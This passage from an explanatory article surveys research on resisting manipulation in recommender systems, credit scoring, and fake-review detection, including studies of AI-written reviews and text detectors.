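The margin protects honest sellers who have bad luck. With a million recommendations in total, a seller who promises 0.6 and delivers 0.5 stays within the margin for about 5,500 recommendations. If the system doesn't know how much each feature matters, it learns this separately for each seller, so one seller's lies can't distort the estimates for another.

For the threat of a ban to be credible, the system must sometimes ban a seller whose product is the best choice for many users. The worst-case bound grows quickly with the number of sellers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it exceeds a million with 16 sellers and a million recommendations. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that a better analysis would lower it a lot.

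In the simulation, five sellers adjusted their descriptions over 20 periods of 10,000 recommendations each. The standard algorithm did better at first, when the sellers were honest, but by the end it was almost as bad as choosing at random. The new algorithm's performance hardly changed. Sellers still altered their descriptions, but they gained little from it.

The method assumes that customer feedback is true, so a seller who exaggerates in the description can also buy five-star reviews to make the feedback match. The method also assumes that no seller ever makes a product look worse than it is. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a seller who occasionally does so can make a product that is the best choice only half the time appear to be the best choice every time.

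### A limit on each rater's influence

Bandit algorithms evaluate the options, but a recommender can also evaluate the people who rate them. Resnick and Sami introduced the influence limiter in 2007 and describe it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. The limiter gives each rater influence over a user's recommendations only to the extent that the rater's earlier ratings helped that user.

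Suppose a bookshop predicts that Anna will give a novel 3 stars, and another reader's rating raises the prediction to 4. If Anna later gives the novel 4 stars, that reader earns credit, and if she gives it 2, the reader loses some. The limiter caps the reader's influence on the next book so that the harm it can do never exceeds the reader's credit so far plus a small starting allowance.

In the earlier example of false profiles, an author gained influence over Anna's recommendations by copying her tastes. Copying her existing ratings wouldn't work here, because a rating earns credit only if it improves a prediction before Anna rates the book herself. The author could build up credit with honest ratings and then use it to promote the novel, but the harm to Anna could exceed the help she had received by no more than the starting allowance.

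To limit the total harm from n false accounts to c, the shop sets each account's allowance at c/n. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, each new account can do at most 0.001 of harm. Adamopoulos's correction reduces the lasting effect of fake reviews on recommendations, whereas the influence limiter reduces their effect from the start and doesn't need to know which accounts are false.

Honest newcomers have to earn their influence too, so the shop ignores some useful ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. With c = 1, the limit on this loss is about twice as high when protecting against a million false accounts as when protecting against a thousand.

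They also prove that any system with the same protection must lose about this much in the worst case, because a well-informed rater looks like a lucky guesser until there are many ratings to judge by. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system with this protection has to ignore everyone's ratings. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for a different setting, in which people repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, and the loss it imposes on each member doesn't depend on the size of the community.

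The influence limiter counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. A false rating may also change how the recommender interprets later ratings, and attackers who know the algorithm can anticipate this. The limiter also depends on users rating what they try. If Anna buys the novel and never rates it, nobody gains or loses credit.

### Budgets, new names and changing quality

A real seller's budget may not be fixed. At $19.40 per fake review, the price in the earlier example by Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 930 fake reviews would cost about $18,000. But if the reviews bring in enough sales to pay for themselves, the seller can spend the profit on more. A restaurant that can change one rating in ten from a thumbs down to a thumbs up will match a competitor whose true share of thumbs up is 0.1 higher, for as long as it keeps doing so. Over a million recommendations, it would alter up to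 100,000 ratings, and the guarantee for UCB would be too weak to rule out any outcome.

Sellers can also start again under a new name. In the UCB example, the worse restaurant gets about 2,800 recommendations without altering any ratings, because the site has to recommend it to learn how good it is. If it then reopens with a clean record, it can get nearly as many again, whereas altering 100 ratings brings in only about 1,700. A deposit or an identity check for new sellers would make restarting harder, but it would also put off honest newcomers.

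Most of these proofs assume that each option's true quality never changes. Lykouris and colleagues count both fake reviews and construction work next to a restaurant as corruption, because both temporarily move ratings away from the long-run average. But a restaurant's ratings can also rise suddenly because it hired a better chef, and a robust algorithm may be slow to adjust. A site could give old ratings less weight, but it would then have to keep testing restaurants it had already ruled out, and saboteurs would again have short records to attack.

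None of these studies reports a test on a live platform. Feng, Golrezaei, Ghaffari and Kleine Buening and their colleagues ran simulations, and the influence limiter is supported by proofs. Companies rarely publish their ranking algorithms, so some may use similar methods without saying so. Feng and colleagues studied simple algorithms partly because companies are likely to use them, which makes their result the most relevant to current practice. Their result applies to a seller who inflates its own ratings, but a platform that runs UCB still needs other protection against rivals who post false complaints.

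## How can a lender learn when applicants adapt to its rules?

A bandit algorithm can recover from a seller's false ratings because it keeps trying the same seller and receiving honest ratings. A lender often decides on an applicant only once, and applicants who know the lender's rule can alter their figures before the lender sees them. The lender therefore needs a rule that still works after applicants adapt to it.

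### Moving the cutoff

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and then each applicant weighs the benefit of approval against the money or effort needed to change their features. The decision-maker wants its decisions to match applicants' original features. In the paper's example, a school selects children by the number of books in their home, because the number correlates with success at school. Parents can respond by filling the attic with unread books.

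Suppose a lender uses a credit score, and only people with a true score of 600 or more are worth lending to. A loan is worth $300 to each applicant, and a credit repair company charges $10 for each extra point. Applicants will then buy up to 30 points to qualify. With a cutoff of 600, everyone with a true score of at least 570 gets a loan. If the lender raises the cutoff to 630, only people with a true score of at least 600 get one.

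Achieving this accuracy harms creditworthy borrowers. Someone with a true score of 610 used to get the loan without buying any points and now has to spend $200 on 20 meaningless ones. If they don't know how to buy points, or think it's dishonest, they don't get the loan.

The higher cutoff also leads to worse decisions if few people respond to the rule. Suppose there are 300 applicants with true scores between 570 and 600, another 300 between 600 and 630, and only a fifth of each group buys points. With a cutoff of 600, the lender approves 60 unsound borrowers, while with a cutoff of 630 it refuses 240 sound ones. If both mistakes cost the same, raising the cutoff helps only when more than half of the applicants buy points.

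Hardt and colleagues extend the idea to many features by assuming that costs are *separable*. In the simplest case, every applicant has a place on a single scale and incurs a cost only by moving up it. A lender that knows these costs can learn a nearly optimal rule from a reasonable number of examples. Without such an assumption, finding a nearly optimal rule can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

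*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes the assumption of separable costs because it implies that, in any pair of applicants, at least one can imitate the other at no cost. This is reasonable for a single score, since the applicant with the higher score can lower it at no cost. But if one applicant has a high income and large debts and another has a low income and no debts, each would incur a cost to imitate the other.

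Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on data about review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method classified spam more accurately than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and its assumptions about how hard gaming is were only roughly right. The data were real, but the researchers modelled the spammers' responses.

### When some applicants can adapt more cheaply

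In the example, the lender can undo the manipulation because everyone can buy the same number of points. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups that face different costs of manipulation. These costs can differ even when the price is the same, because $300 is a bigger sacrifice for a poor applicant than for a rich one.

Suppose people in group A still pay $10 a point and can gain up to 30 points, but people in group B pay $30 a point and can gain only 10. The ideal cutoff is 630 for group A and 610 for group B. The lender has to use the same cutoff for both, as the law often requires when the groups differ in a characteristic such as race.

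| Cutoff | Group A: unsound borrowers approved | Group B: sound borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 610 | True scores from 580 to 600 | None |
| 620 | True scores from 590 to 600 | True scores from 600 to 610 |
| 630 | None | True scores from 600 to 620 |

Whichever of these cutoffs the lender chooses, its mistakes favour group A. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for any sensible cutoff in their model, even if the lender knows both groups' costs exactly. They prove a similar result when there are many features and costs are linear.

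If applicants are spread evenly over the scores, a lender that loses more from a bad loan than from a missed good one will set its cutoff at 630, and all of its mistakes will then affect group B.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing group B's costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 610 because losing a sound customer costs it more than making a bad loan. It then pays half of group B's costs, which lets group B gain 20 points instead of 10, and the lender raises the cutoff to 620.

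A member of group B with a true score of 605 used to buy 5 points for $150 and now has to buy 15 for $225. A member with 615 used to pay nothing and now pays $75. In group A, people with true scores between 580 and 590 lose their loans, and those who still need points have to buy 10 more. Only the lender gains, and only if the bad loans it avoids would have cost more than the subsidy.

### Learning only from granted loans

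So far we have assumed that the lender knows which true scores are good enough. In practice it has to learn this from repayment, which it sees only on the loans it grants. In *Strategic Apple Tasting*, Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023) study this one-sided feedback when applicants also alter their features. The title refers to a problem in which you can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

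In this model, the expected return on a loan is a weighted sum of the applicant's true features, and the lender doesn't know the weights. Each applicant can move their features by at most a fixed distance, δ, and moves no further than necessary.

The lender first approves one applicant for each feature, regardless of their figures. These applicants have no reason to alter their figures, so the lender can use their repayments to make a first estimate of the weights. For later applicants, it calculates the cutoff from the current weights and raises it by the most that anyone could gain through manipulation. It approves everyone who reaches the raised cutoff, but updates the weights using only those strictly above it.

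In the earlier example, an applicant who buys points to reach 630 will stop at exactly 630. A person with 655 therefore hasn't bought any, and the lender can safely learn from that person's repayment. A person with exactly 630 may really have 605, so the lender approves the loan but leaves it out of the data. If a fixed share of the records were false, the weights would stay wrong no matter how many loans the lender made.

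Harris and colleagues measure regret against how the best fixed rule would perform if all applicants reported their true features. Their method's regret over T applicants grows roughly with √T. With a hundred times as many applicants, total regret grows only about tenfold, so regret per applicant falls by about nine tenths.

The limit also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features, d, because fewer applicants end up clearly above the cutoff. Harris and colleagues therefore offer an alternative. The lender approves everyone for an initial period, estimates the weights and then stops learning. By combining the two methods, it can limit its expected regret to roughly the smaller of

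d^(5/2) ÷ (1 − δ)^(d/2) × √T  and  d × T^(2/3)

With ten features, a δ of 0.1 and a million applicants, the first expression is about 535,000 and the second is 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first becomes smaller only after about 24 billion applicants. So in practice the guarantee depends on the initial period of approving everyone, which is expensive. Monedo, the Spanish lender, approved some applications at random, and two thirds of those loans went bad.

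With Monedo's 2,409 features and a million applicants, even the second expression is about 24 million. If each wrong decision adds at most 1 to the lender's loss, the total loss cannot exceed one million. The guarantee would therefore be useful only to a lender that used far fewer features.

The method also makes strong assumptions. Applicants have to know the rule and stop exactly at the cutoff, although Harris and colleagues can allow for a limited overshoot. A borrower who doesn't know the cutoff and adds extra points to be safe could end up well above it and contaminate the data. Applicants also have to be varied enough for the lender to learn about every feature from those it approves. Finally, the method assumes that the lender sees the return on each loan before deciding on the next applicant, but a real lender may wait months.

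If some applicants can't change their features as much as others, the data stay clean, but the lender will refuse some creditworthy applicants who can't reach the raised cutoff. A separate algorithm does not assume that applicants are a random sample. Its regret grows almost in proportion to the number of applicants when there are many features, and the computation it needs grows exponentially.

### Models fitted under old incentives

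Even years of repayment records can be a poor guide for a lender, because they come from a time when people had different reasons to report or ignore information. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines how such changes in incentives made default models less accurate for American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. Over this period, lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors through *securitisation*, which bundles loans into securities.

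A lender that keeps a mortgage has reason to use everything it knows about the borrower, including whether the borrower's job seems secure. Investors see only a few reported figures, such as the credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore gains little by refusing someone with good figures but an insecure job. Rajan and colleagues found that lenders came to base interest rates only on the reported figures. Among borrowers with similar reported figures, those who got loans became riskier.

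Suppose 100 applicants report identical figures, but 20 of them have insecure jobs. Half of those 20 would default, compared with 5 percent of the others. A lender that keeps its loans turns down 15 of the 20 and has a default rate of about 8 percent. A lender that sells its loans approves all 100 and has a default rate of 14 percent. A model fitted to the first lender's records would predict 8 percent for both lenders, even though every reported figure is true.

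Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from years with little securitisation and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. Falling house prices also raised defaults on the later loans, so lenders' incentives need not explain the whole error. How the error varied across borrowers is better evidence of the incentives' effect than its total size. Loan officers at the European bank caused a similar problem by falsifying applicants' debts until the software approved the applications.

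A lender can refit its model regularly, but each new model changes applicants' incentives again. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a rule based on three behaviours. The most informative behaviour was also the easiest to fake, and half of the people could fake all three much more easily than the other half.

The first rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data, but about 4,200 once people responded to it. Refitting moved the weight to other behaviours and cut the error to about 1,500. People then stopped faking the first behaviour, which made it look informative again, so the next refit brought back the original rule and its error. The rules were still alternating after a thousand refits. A rule that anticipated people's responses had an error of about 7.

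Björkegren and colleagues chose these numbers to show how badly refitting can perform. In simulations based on their data from Kenya, refitting did almost as well as anticipation after about four rounds, but then got worse, slightly for one outcome and more for another. Four rounds could take a lender years, because it has to wait each time to see which loans default.

### An experiment in Kenya

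Björkegren and colleagues also tested whether a rule can anticipate manipulation by real people. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that estimate their creditworthiness from how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid participants according to its predictions about them.

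To find out how easily people could change each behaviour, the researchers first paid them to change it. One week, the app might offer a participant 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Other participants earned money for texts they sent in the evening or lost some for calls they received during working hours. The researchers assigned the behaviour and the amount at random, and compared the results with weeks when the payment didn't depend on phone use.

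In their model, each further change is harder than the one before, so that

change in behaviour = payment per action ÷ cost

The estimated cost, in cents per action squared, was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. Paying one cent per text should therefore lead to about 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per call should lead to only about two extra calls. The number of texts or calls a person received was harder to change than the number they sent or made, since it depends on other people. The average length of a call was very hard to change, with an estimated cost of over 3 million. Some of the underlying measurements were imprecise. For example, the simple estimate for texts was 24.5 extra texts for each cent paid, with a standard error of 16.

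Here too, people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the rule could subtract 29 from each person's total, as the lender in the first example raised its cutoff by 30 points. Because the increase varies, the app can't tell whether someone with many texts normally sends that many or is good at gaming the rule. The robust rule therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change, even if they predicted well before anyone had a reason to change them.

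In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income or a good score on an intelligence test. The experiment randomly assigned participants to a standard rule, which ignored manipulation, or a robust one. Some learned only which characteristic the app predicted. Others saw the formula and could use a calculator to see how much different behaviour would earn them.

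For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call a person made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text they sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction to 0.11 cents, with a further 0.12 cents for texts sent or received in the evening.

The table shows the typical error in dollars (root mean squared error) over all the characteristics the app tried to guess. An error is the difference between the payment a person got and the correct payment for their true characteristic.

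| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, with a secret formula | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, with a published formula | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse when nobody had a reason to manipulate, but its error was 11 percent smaller when the formula was public. This reduction was statistically significant for all the characteristics together, but not for income alone.

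The standard rule's error was $4.64 after its formula was published, much lower than the $7.78 the researchers' model had predicted. The model correctly predicted which rule would do better but greatly overestimated the difference, perhaps because real people game a rule less thoroughly than the model assumes.

The phone data also explained only about 3 percent of the differences in income and intelligence, so even the standard rule had little accuracy to lose. Results could differ for a lender whose model has stronger predictors and whose applicants need money urgently. The experiment shows that anticipating manipulation can work with real people, but it didn't measure repayment.

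Many people apply for a loan only once, so a lender can't watch them respond to different payments over several weeks. In an online appendix to the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) therefore re-estimated the costs using only one randomly chosen week of incentives per person. They repeated this many times, and the average results were almost identical to the full estimates. Individual repetitions varied much more, so a lender would need a large sample.

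The appendix also tests a cheaper method, asking people how they thought Kenyans would respond to the payments. In a simulation for income with a published formula, costs based on these guesses produced about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did, but they produced none for intelligence.

### Secret and published rules

In the Kenyan experiment, publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23 percent. The published robust rule had an error 9.3 percent higher than that of the secret standard formula, and it performed about 11 percent worse than it did when kept secret.

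Secrecy helped partly because people guessed wrong. When the formula was secret, only 38 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the app rewarded, compared with 75 percent when it was public. Most of the changes were too small to measure reliably, but the difference suggests that people respond quite differently when they know the formula.

A lender can keep its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule can leak, and that outsiders can often work it out from the lender's decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for several months. Once he had worked out the algorithm, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Ordinary borrowers can't run an experiment like that, so secrecy may do more to stop honest people from improving their figures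 than to stop professional fraudsters.

Secrecy also makes decisions harder to contest. Suppose a lender refuses someone because its records wrongly include another person's debt. Unless the lender says that debt was the reason, the applicant may not know there is a mistake to correct, and the lender may never learn of it.

A lender could publish the features it uses but keep their weights secret. This would let people check their records without telling them exactly how much to change. In theory, uncertainty about the weights also discourages risk-averse people from spending money on manipulation. The Kenyan experiment only compared full disclosure with none, so it doesn't show how well partial disclosure would work.

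### Gaming and real improvement

Some changes that raise a score also make the borrower safer. Paying off a credit card for good leaves more money for other debts, but paying it just before the bank reports the balance and then spending again only improves the credit record. If the 30 extra points in the first example came from paying off debt for good, someone who went from 580 to 610 would now be a sound borrower, and a lender that raised its cutoff to 630 would refuse that person by mistake.

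A lender can encourage useful changes by relying on features that cause repayment rather than ones that are only correlated with it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) compares this to an exam that leads students to study. But such a rule can predict less accurately because it leaves out useful information, according to *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023). For example, the number of texts a person sends may help predict their income, even though sending fewer texts won't make them richer.

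Manipulation can even make predictions more accurate if it is easiest for the people the lender wants as borrowers. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in mobile money accounts was to qualify for larger loans. Those savings could still help them repay. Keeping up a balance for months may also be easier for people with a steady income, in which case the balance helps the lender predict repayment. But someone could have the same balance on the day of the application by borrowing money from a cousin for a week, so a lender would do better to use the average balance over several months.

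## How well can manipulated feedback be detected?

Robust algorithms limit the damage from false feedback without having to identify it, but platforms also try to find and delete fake reviews. To build or test a detector, a platform needs some reviews that it already knows to be fake or honest. This *ground truth* is hard to get. A fact-checker can compare a false news story with the facts, but *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) points out that reviews offer no such objective truth, because a fake review misrepresents only the writer's own opinion.

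### Training on the wrong fakes

Most researchers have trained their detectors on substitutes for confirmed fake reviews. Some use reviews that a platform has filtered out, as the study of Boston restaurants did with Yelp. A detector trained this way learns to copy the filter and learns nothing about the fakes that got past it. Other researchers commission fakes or generate them with a language model. These are certainly fake, but people who write them for a researcher don't risk losing a refund if Amazon deletes the review, so they have less reason to evade detection.

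In *Combat AI With AI*, Gambetti and Han (2023) took 12,000 restaurant reviews by "elite" Yelp users, whom Yelp vets, and had the language model GPT-3 write an imitation of each. They trained a detector to tell the two sets apart and ran it on other Yelp reviews. The reviews it flagged had higher ratings, and tended to come from users with little history and be about restaurants with few visitors. Nobody knows whether a machine wrote the flagged reviews. Those restaurants may well have cheated, or honest newcomers may simply write less like elite users.

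*Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) used better labels. Its data included the roughly 1,500 Amazon products from the earlier study of the Facebook groups and 2,714 competing products, though the sellers of some competing products may have bought reviews elsewhere. The labels also apply to whole products, so they don't show which reviews are fake.

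### When most reviews are honest

Honest reviews usually outnumber fake ones, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag many honest reviews. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 reviews, 10 percent of them fake, and its detector catches 80 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest reviews. It would flag 8,000 fake reviews and 4,500 honest ones, so 36 percent of the flagged reviews would be honest.

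| | Fake | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 4,500 | 12,500 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 85,500 | 87,500 |
| All reviews | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 12,500 flagged reviews, 36 percent are honest. If 1 percent of all reviews were fake, the same detector would flag 800 fakes and 4,950 honest reviews, so 86 percent of the flagged reviews would be honest.

Deleting every review the detector flags may still be worthwhile, because it cuts the share of fakes from 10 percent to 2.3 percent, which helps a recommender that learns from all the reviews together. But it harms particular people, such as the owner of a new restaurant that loses two of its five honest reviews. A platform that wants to avoid this can require stronger evidence before flagging a review. If the detector then wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of honest reviews but catches just half of the fakes, 8 percent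 of the flagged reviews are honest, and 5,000 fakes stay up.

The number of flagged reviews also differs from the number of fakes, which is 10,000 here and not 12,500. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for this:

share that is fake = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, that is (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10. Platforms rarely publish their error rates, so outsiders usually can't do this calculation.

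### Clues in the text

A text-based detector looks for words and writing habits that are more common in fake reviews than in honest ones. A standard method gives each word a high score if it appears often in one product's reviews and rarely in other products' reviews. The detector then learns which scores are associated with fake reviews. According to Gambetti and Han, such methods classified more than 85 percent of reviews correctly in a 2011 experiment, while people in several studies classified between 52 and 65 percent correctly.

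Recruited reviewers make detection harder because they write in their own words and need a convincing review to get their refund. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Brett Hollenbeck, one of the researchers who studied the Facebook groups, says this is why many text-based methods work poorly. If a platform starts filtering a certain phrase, reviewers can stop using it without losing anything.

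Hollenbeck suggests that shoppers ignore five-star reviews, read the most recent reviews, and check whether the one-star reviews complain about the product itself. This advice relies on disappointed customers, so it works only after some people have bought a bad product.

### Reviews written by AI

Sellers can now use a language model to write fake reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people in the United Kingdom 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by a ChatGPT model. The researchers instructed the model to vary the length, use a casual tone and make occasional spelling mistakes. Participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They recognised 66 percent of the real reviews but only 36 percent of the fakes. Seven leading chatbots judged the same reviews and did no better.

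Software built to recognise AI text detects it much better than chatbots do. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on texts that included 200 human-written Amazon reviews from before 2020 and versions of them written by four language models.

| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | AI reviews missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
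| Pangram | 0.5% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0% to 1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5% to 5% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 31% | 26% to 51% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose each detector's cutoff using the same texts they tested it on. A rate of 0.5 percent is also just one review out of 200. The reviews were fairly long, at about 80 words, whereas Meng and colleagues found that Amazon's home and kitchen reviews averaged 30. On passages of fewer than 50 words, only Pangram remained reliable. It also remained reliable on AI text that had been disguised by a rewriting tool called a "humanizer", while GPTZero and Originality.ai did not.

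Newer tests give mixed results. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by newer language models. The detectors missed at most 1 percent of passages written from a simple prompt, but between 10 and 18 percent when the researchers gave the models five passages by an author to imitate. A reviewer could give a model their own old reviews to imitate, though nobody has measured how well that would work on a text of 30 words. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) reports only moderate performance for a different set of detectors on 32,000 texts, a quarter of them Yelp reviews, and performance varied widely between kinds of text.

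Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reliably identify fake reviews. A platform that deleted every AI-written review could remove reviews by honest customers who used a chatbot to correct their grammar, especially in a second language, while keeping fake reviews that recruited reviewers wrote themselves.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, tried to measure the use of AI in reviews without examining their text. They analysed 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers review companies. Trustpilot marks some reviews as verified because it can connect them to a real transaction. The researchers compared verified and unverified reviews shortly before and after ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a model. In the week after these dates, the ratings of unverified reviews fell relative to verified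 ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star reviews.

The effect was small and came from new models rather than lower prices. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies use AI to attack competitors, or that Trustpilot removes fake praise more effectively than fake complaints. Unhappy customers may also be using better chatbots to write genuine complaints they would otherwise not have bothered with. The method detects only changes around the ten dates, so it can't measure what share of reviews AI writes.

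### Products that share reviewers

He and colleagues looked for something that sellers can't change by rewriting a review. They drew a network in which each product is a point, and a line connects two products if the same person reviewed both. Products whose sellers buy reviews form tight clusters in this network because the sellers recruit reviewers from the same small pool.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two products each have 50 reviewers. If these are random members of the 6.1 million people who reviewed Amazon's home and kitchen products, the expected number of shared reviewers is

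50 × 50 ÷ 6,100,000 = 0.0004

If both sellers recruit at random from one Facebook group with 16,000 members, the expected overlap is 50 × 50 ÷ 16,000, or about 0.16, which is nearly 400 times as high. Most members probably don't accept many offers, so the real overlap should be even larger.

The most useful measure was the *clustering coefficient*. If two products are called neighbours when they share reviewers, this is the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. For example, a kettle with four neighbours has six such pairs, and if five of them share reviewers, its coefficient is 5/6. The next most useful measure was *eigenvector centrality*, which is high if a product shares reviewers with products that themselves share many reviewers with others.

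He and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 percent of the products and tested it on the rest, using different kinds of information.

| Information used | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 79.7% | 16.1% | 82.1% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 74.8% | 14.2% | 81.1% |
| Review text | 55.9% | 7.1% | 77.0% |
| Images | 34.3% | 20.8% | 59.9% |
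| All of these | 83.2% | 11.9% | 86.0% |

Network features were only slightly more accurate than ratings and timing, so their main advantage is that they're harder to manipulate. Text features missed nearly half of the review buyers but produced the fewest false alarms. UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* gives an accuracy of 93 percent for an earlier version of the study. That figure probably corresponds to the 93.2 percent in the published version, which is the chance that the full classifier ranks a random review buyer above a random other product, rather than its accuracy.

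More than a third of the products in this test had bought reviews, which makes detection look easier than it would be across a whole shop. The researchers therefore turned to about 65,000 home and kitchen products with 11 million reviews. Because they didn't know which of these sellers had bought reviews, they used software to sort the products into 20 groups by network position, ratings and timing. Two groups, with 3.4 percent of the products, contained about 70 percent of the products that the trained classifier flagged as having bought reviews. The classifier flagged 83 percent of the products in one of these two groups.

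This suggests that a platform could find suspicious clusters without any labels. But the classifier and the grouping used much of the same information, so some agreement was inevitable. The classifier identified only about 930 of the roughly 2,200 products in the two groups as review buyers, so a platform that penalised everything in both groups could punish well over a thousand sellers on weak evidence.

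### What evasion would cost

To avoid the clusters, a seller has to find reviewers who don't work for other sellers buying fake reviews. He and colleagues argue that this would be very costly but don't give an estimate. In the earlier example of a $25 product, a fake review cost the seller $19.40 and paid for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the seller had to offer such a reviewer another $10, the review would cost $29.40 and need about 3.7 extra sales. That would deter some sellers, but not one whose ranking rises a lot with each review.

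Reviewers could also disguise themselves by reviewing many ordinary products, which would add links to honest sellers and make the clusters less distinct. Osborne (2026) reports in *Five Stars Only* that review brokers have kept up with better detection by developing more sophisticated ways to evade it.

Fake reviews are also hard to detect on new products. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) notes that shops add and remove products every day, and that a group of fake reviewers can quickly supply most of a product's first reviews. A product with five reviews has few links to analyse, but if the platform waits for more reviews, the fake ones may have a lasting effect on its recommendations before they are detected.

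Shared reviewers can also have innocent causes. Amazon's Vine programme probably creates clusters, though Amazon knows which reviews come from it. A seller could also buy fake reviews for a competitor to get that competitor into trouble. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) presents a new detector of this general kind. It warns that a high score doesn't establish intent or wrongdoing, and recommends human review before any penalty.

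### One in eight verified five-star reviews

Outsiders can see enough of the network to look for recruitment. Using only public data, Overgoor and colleagues identified 92.2 percent of the recruited reviewers whom researchers had observed independently. They also looked for bursts of many reviews for one product within a short time. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts, 87 belonged to products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. The other 13 could be mistakes, or the sellers could have recruited elsewhere.

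Neither result includes the false alarm rate, which matters because a method that flagged every reviewer on Amazon would recover all the recruited ones. The 87 percent figure is more informative, but it covers only the most obvious cases and would probably be lower further down the list.

Overgoor and colleagues then applied the method to a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023. About one in eight verified five-star reviews belonged to structures that looked like coordinated recruitment. Among all five-star reviews, the share was nearly one in five, so the share among unverified reviews must have been higher.

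This is good evidence that recruitment on Amazon goes far beyond a few hundred careless sellers, but one in eight is the share of reviews the method flags, not the share that are fake. If the method catches 92 percent of recruited reviews and never flags an honest one, 13.6 percent of reviews are recruited. If it also flags 5 percent of honest reviews, the figure drops to 8.6 percent. Recruitment through private channels could raise the true figure, because the method finds only campaigns that leave public traces. The estimate also leaves out reviews with fewer than five stars, including fake complaints.

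Other estimates vary at least as much. UCLA Anderson Review gives a range from 4 percent to more than 30 percent. A 2023 study for the British government, which Meng and colleagues cite, concluded that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. These studies cover different sites and use different definitions, so an average of them would mean little.

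### What platforms can see

Platforms have much more data than outside researchers. Amazon says it looks for connections between customer accounts, seller accounts, products and brands, so it may already use a method like that of He and colleagues. It screens each review before publication, and its investigators look at doubtful cases, so outsiders see only the reviews that pass.

Platforms also miss some evidence of manipulation. Amazon says that sellers and reviewers make their deals elsewhere, which hides the connections between their accounts. Researchers who join the Facebook groups where these deals are made can observe the deal itself, which is better evidence of fraud than anything in the resulting review.

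For Google Maps, outside counts and the company's own figures differ widely. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, reports an outside count of 2.7 million reviews, about one in fifty of which disappeared within a week. The outsiders couldn't tell from a disappearance alone whether Google or the reviewer had removed the review. Samantaray (2026), writing for Google in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, reports that in 2025 the company published more than a billion reviews and blocked or removed over 292 million, roughly 23 percent of the total. Google probably stopped most of the blocked or removed reviews before anyone outside could see them.

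### Why removal counts don't measure fraud

The table shows the companies' own figures. Those for Trustpilot come from NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026).

| Platform and year | Reviews blocked or removed | What the company counts |
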